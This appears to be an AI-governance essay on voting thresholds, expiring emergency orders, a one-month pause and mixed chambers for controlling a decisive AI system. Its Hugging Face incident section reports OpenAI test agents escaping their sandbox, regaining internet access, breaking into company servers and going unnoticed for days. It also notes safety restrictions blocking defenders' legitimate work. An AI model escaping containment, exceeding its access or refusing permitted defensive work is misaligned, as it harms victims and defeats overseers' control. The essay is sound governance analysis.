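Deleting a model's weights should require as many keys as changing the specification, because nobody can reverse it. By contrast, OpenAI could undo the steps it took after one of its research models helped break into another company in July 2026. It deactivated and encrypted the model, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

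### Deciding which rule applies

Once decisions have different thresholds, key holders will argue about which threshold applies. Under the Intelsat plan, as summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States makes daily decisions. If it also decided what counts as a daily decision, it could label difficult decisions as daily and make them alone.

The Security Council has argued over who decides whether a question is procedural and therefore exempt from the veto. In 1945 the great powers declared that they could veto this preliminary decision. A permanent member could then veto twice, first to make a matter substantive and then to defeat it. In 1959 the Soviet Union tried this to prevent an inquiry in Laos. The Council's president ruled that the matter was procedural, and the inquiry went ahead.

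The holders of a decisive system could list the categories in advance and put doubtful uses under the strictest rule. Any group large enough to block a use could also insist on putting a task in the stricter category. That would cause some needless delays, but it would stop the majority from relabelling a cyberattack as maintenance.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of them escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, had administrator-level access to several groups of machines by the next day, and ended the attack on 13 July. Forlini dates the start of the incident to 9 July, when an agent took over an application on another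 company's cloud service.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

Eight days passed between the first entry and the stop because the people who could have stopped the agents did not know what the agents were doing. No voting rule caused the delay. Even a 5-of-5 rule would have added only two or three days, so good monitoring matters more than the voting threshold in this kind of emergency. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister reported that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June, about three months earlier, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

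The incident also supports a demanding rule for restarting. OpenAI's security team responded to trouble with the test infrastructure on 5 July, and the tests resumed after it made repairs. By 8 July the agents had regained access to the internet. In late May an internal team had seen an agent communicating and using the internet without authorisation, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of this. A second approver might have asked the right question, but only if somebody had passed on the May report.

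Hugging Face's defenders first tried Anthropic's models, but safety restrictions blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A strict rule for use can therefore hurt the victim of an attack. Key holders could reduce this risk by approving a list of purely defensive tasks in advance.

### How fast international bodies act

The Security Council can act within a day, as it did over Kuwait, but other cases have taken much longer:

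| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | Security Council orders all states to freeze terrorists' assets, 28 September | 17 days |
| World Health Organization learns of a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | It declares an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the break-in, 16 July 2026 | Security Council meets on AI, 23 September | 69 days |
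| World Health Organization calls Covid-19 a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | Security Council passes its first resolution on it, 1 July | 112 days |
| Chernobyl reactor explodes, 26 April 1986 | States adopt a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents, 26 September | 153 days |

According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, the September 2026 meeting was one in a series on AI that began in 2023. It was therefore only partly a response to the break-in. The meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, RMF24 reports. The Covid-19 resolution took so long because the United States and China argued over whether to mention the World Health Organization, but nearly every government supported acting against terrorists in September 2001.

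The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents about ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that their new dialogue was due to meet by November. In mid-November it was still unclear who would be at each end of the channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Leaders can agree quickly in a meeting and leave the details open. The two countries' November understanding on military AI did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

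These bodies had to negotiate texts, and a group that only approves or refuses a prepared request should be quicker. But MIRI's summary of its draft agreement gives a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. The first order to stop the system should therefore come from people who watch it continuously. Because they can act before any vote, their order should expire after a set time unless governments prolong it.

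### Emergency orders that expire

Under the MIRI draft, if waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size at which computer clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

This protects both governments against an overzealous official, but the old rule returns if they disagree. At the refusal rates assumed earlier for a club of two, between 19% and 64% of justified emergency limits would lapse. A rival that benefited from the old limit would only have to wait a month. For new restrictions, a safer default is to keep the emergency rule until a majority of a larger council votes to end it. A council of two cannot do this, because a majority would require both members.

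Aarne and Petrie propose chip rules that also expire unless enough approvers extend them, but they warn that some approvers might cheat. All the approvers might sign a stricter update while a few secretly also sign an extension of the old rules and keep using those in some of their data centres. Requiring many approvers to sign an extension makes this harder. Chips could also prove which version they run, or the device that stores an approver's key could refuse to sign two conflicting versions.

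Emergency powers outlast their purpose most easily when their holder can renew them. The Roman Republic limited a dictator to six months, but Julius Caesar accepted the office for ten years in 46 BC and for life two years later. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and every later one needs 60%. If the five holders of a decisive system used a similar scale for emergencies, two might authorise a week of defensive action, three a month, and four anything longer.

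Expiry gives much less protection against irreversible acts, because a week may be long enough to commit one. Emergency authority should therefore cover stopping the system and a short list of defensive tasks, but never changes to the specification.

### A one-month pause and a convention

Forethought has proposed a much larger stop, in which the United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month when AI reached an agreed threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators, would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold, so the panel would in effect hold a stop key that it could use once.

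During that month the United States would host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and did not steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They could also extend the pause.

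The timing is the best part of the idea. The threshold should come early enough that other states could still threaten to withhold equipment or steal weights, and late enough that politicians could see the danger and AI could help delegates deliberate. The United States might accept because a pause would make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely. Forethought also suggests that AI researchers could agree to stop work if the United States broke its promise.

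However, a month is very short for this agenda. The San Francisco conference took two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, starting from a draft the great powers had negotiated the previous year. Forethought expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with constitutions. A month would also use up a third of a three-month lead, and Forethought concedes that the plan might fail if the front-runner's lead were only a few months.

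The thirty-day deadline favours the leading state. Forethought thinks the United States would probably still make the final decisions, so it could wait out the talks and then restart. An open-ended pause would favour states that are behind, which could drag out the talks. As a compromise, a third of the delegations could extend the pause once, by a month, and any further extension would require two thirds.

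Forethought considers the objection that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. It replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could require later development to happen in an international project. The second reply is stronger, but the project would need its keys in place before the pause ended. Similarly, in the off-switch scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, states build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work before deciding on a global halt.

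### Governments, employers and workers

A mixed roster would give keys to different kinds of holder and require more than one kind to agree. The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, has the longest experience with this. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. Delegates vote individually, and a labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast.

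Governments have half the votes, so if each group votes as one, they need either the employers or the workers to adopt a convention. Employers and workers can block a convention together, but neither can do so alone. Committees, which do most of the drafting, usually weight the votes so that the three groups have equal strength and any two can outvote the third. Unlike these groups, each of the Seabed Authority's chambers can block a decision by itself.

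Abstaining can work almost like a veto. In 2005 delegates voted 288 to 8 for a convention on working conditions in fishing, but it failed because 139 others, including most of the employers, abstained. Abstentions did not count towards the quorum, and the vote fell one short. Two years later the conference passed a revised text by 437 votes to 2. The delay probably produced a better convention, or at least one that more employers accepted.

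Other disputes lasted longer. In 2012 the employers refused to let a conference committee examine individual countries' records because they disagreed with the ILO's experts about whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion.

The three groups are a check only if they are independent. When the United States left the ILO in 1977, one of its complaints was that the employers' and workers' delegates from communist countries answered to their governments. The United States returned in 1980. The ILO also has an easier task than the controllers of a decisive system, because its conventions bind only the states that ratify them, so an outvoted government can decline to ratify and change nothing.

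### States, developers and a citizens' panel

A comparable roster for a decisive system might have a chamber of states, a chamber of developers and a citizens' panel. If each chamber acts as a single holder that independently makes the wrong choice one time in ten, requiring all three to agree cuts the chance of abuse from 10% to 0.1% but blocks 27% of needed actions. If any two are enough, as in the ILO's committees, the chance of abuse and the chance of blocking a needed action are both 2.8%. As with single holders, most of this protection disappears if the chambers often act as one, perhaps because the same company supplies all their information.

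Like any key holder, a chamber is a useful check only if it has a reason to refuse an abuse that the others favour. Rival states have such a reason, and they can also enforce decisions. Members of a citizens' panel would not share in the gains from an abuse. Developers know the system best, but an attack on an outside country might do them no harm and even bring them contracts. Requiring their consent to each use would mostly add another veto, which they could trade for lighter regulation.

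It makes more sense to give the three chambers different keys than identical ones. Developers would probably notice a fault first, so they could be allowed to stop the system briefly and required to report what they found. States would approve its uses, but any attack on outsiders would also need the panel's consent. States and the panel would both have to agree to change the specification. Developers would test the new version and publish the results, but would not vote on rules that govern their own conduct. The panel would be too slow to approve emergency stops, so it would review them afterwards.

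Each kind of decision needs its own rule for deadlock. If the chambers cannot agree on an attack, it should not happen. If they cannot agree to restart a halted system, it could run under the restricted baseline in the meantime. For ordinary uses, the panel might only be able to delay a decision, as Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. If the panel rejected an amendment that the states wanted, the states could put it to a second panel with a different briefing team, and drop it if that panel also refused.

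A joint vote can also break a deadlock, though it may let one chamber decide alone. In 1974 Australia's two houses of parliament sat together to vote on six bills that the Senate had blocked. The House of Representatives had 127 members and the Senate 60, and all six bills passed. If fifteen states and a hundred citizens voted jointly, the citizens could outvote all the states, but giving each state ten votes would let the states outvote all the citizens.
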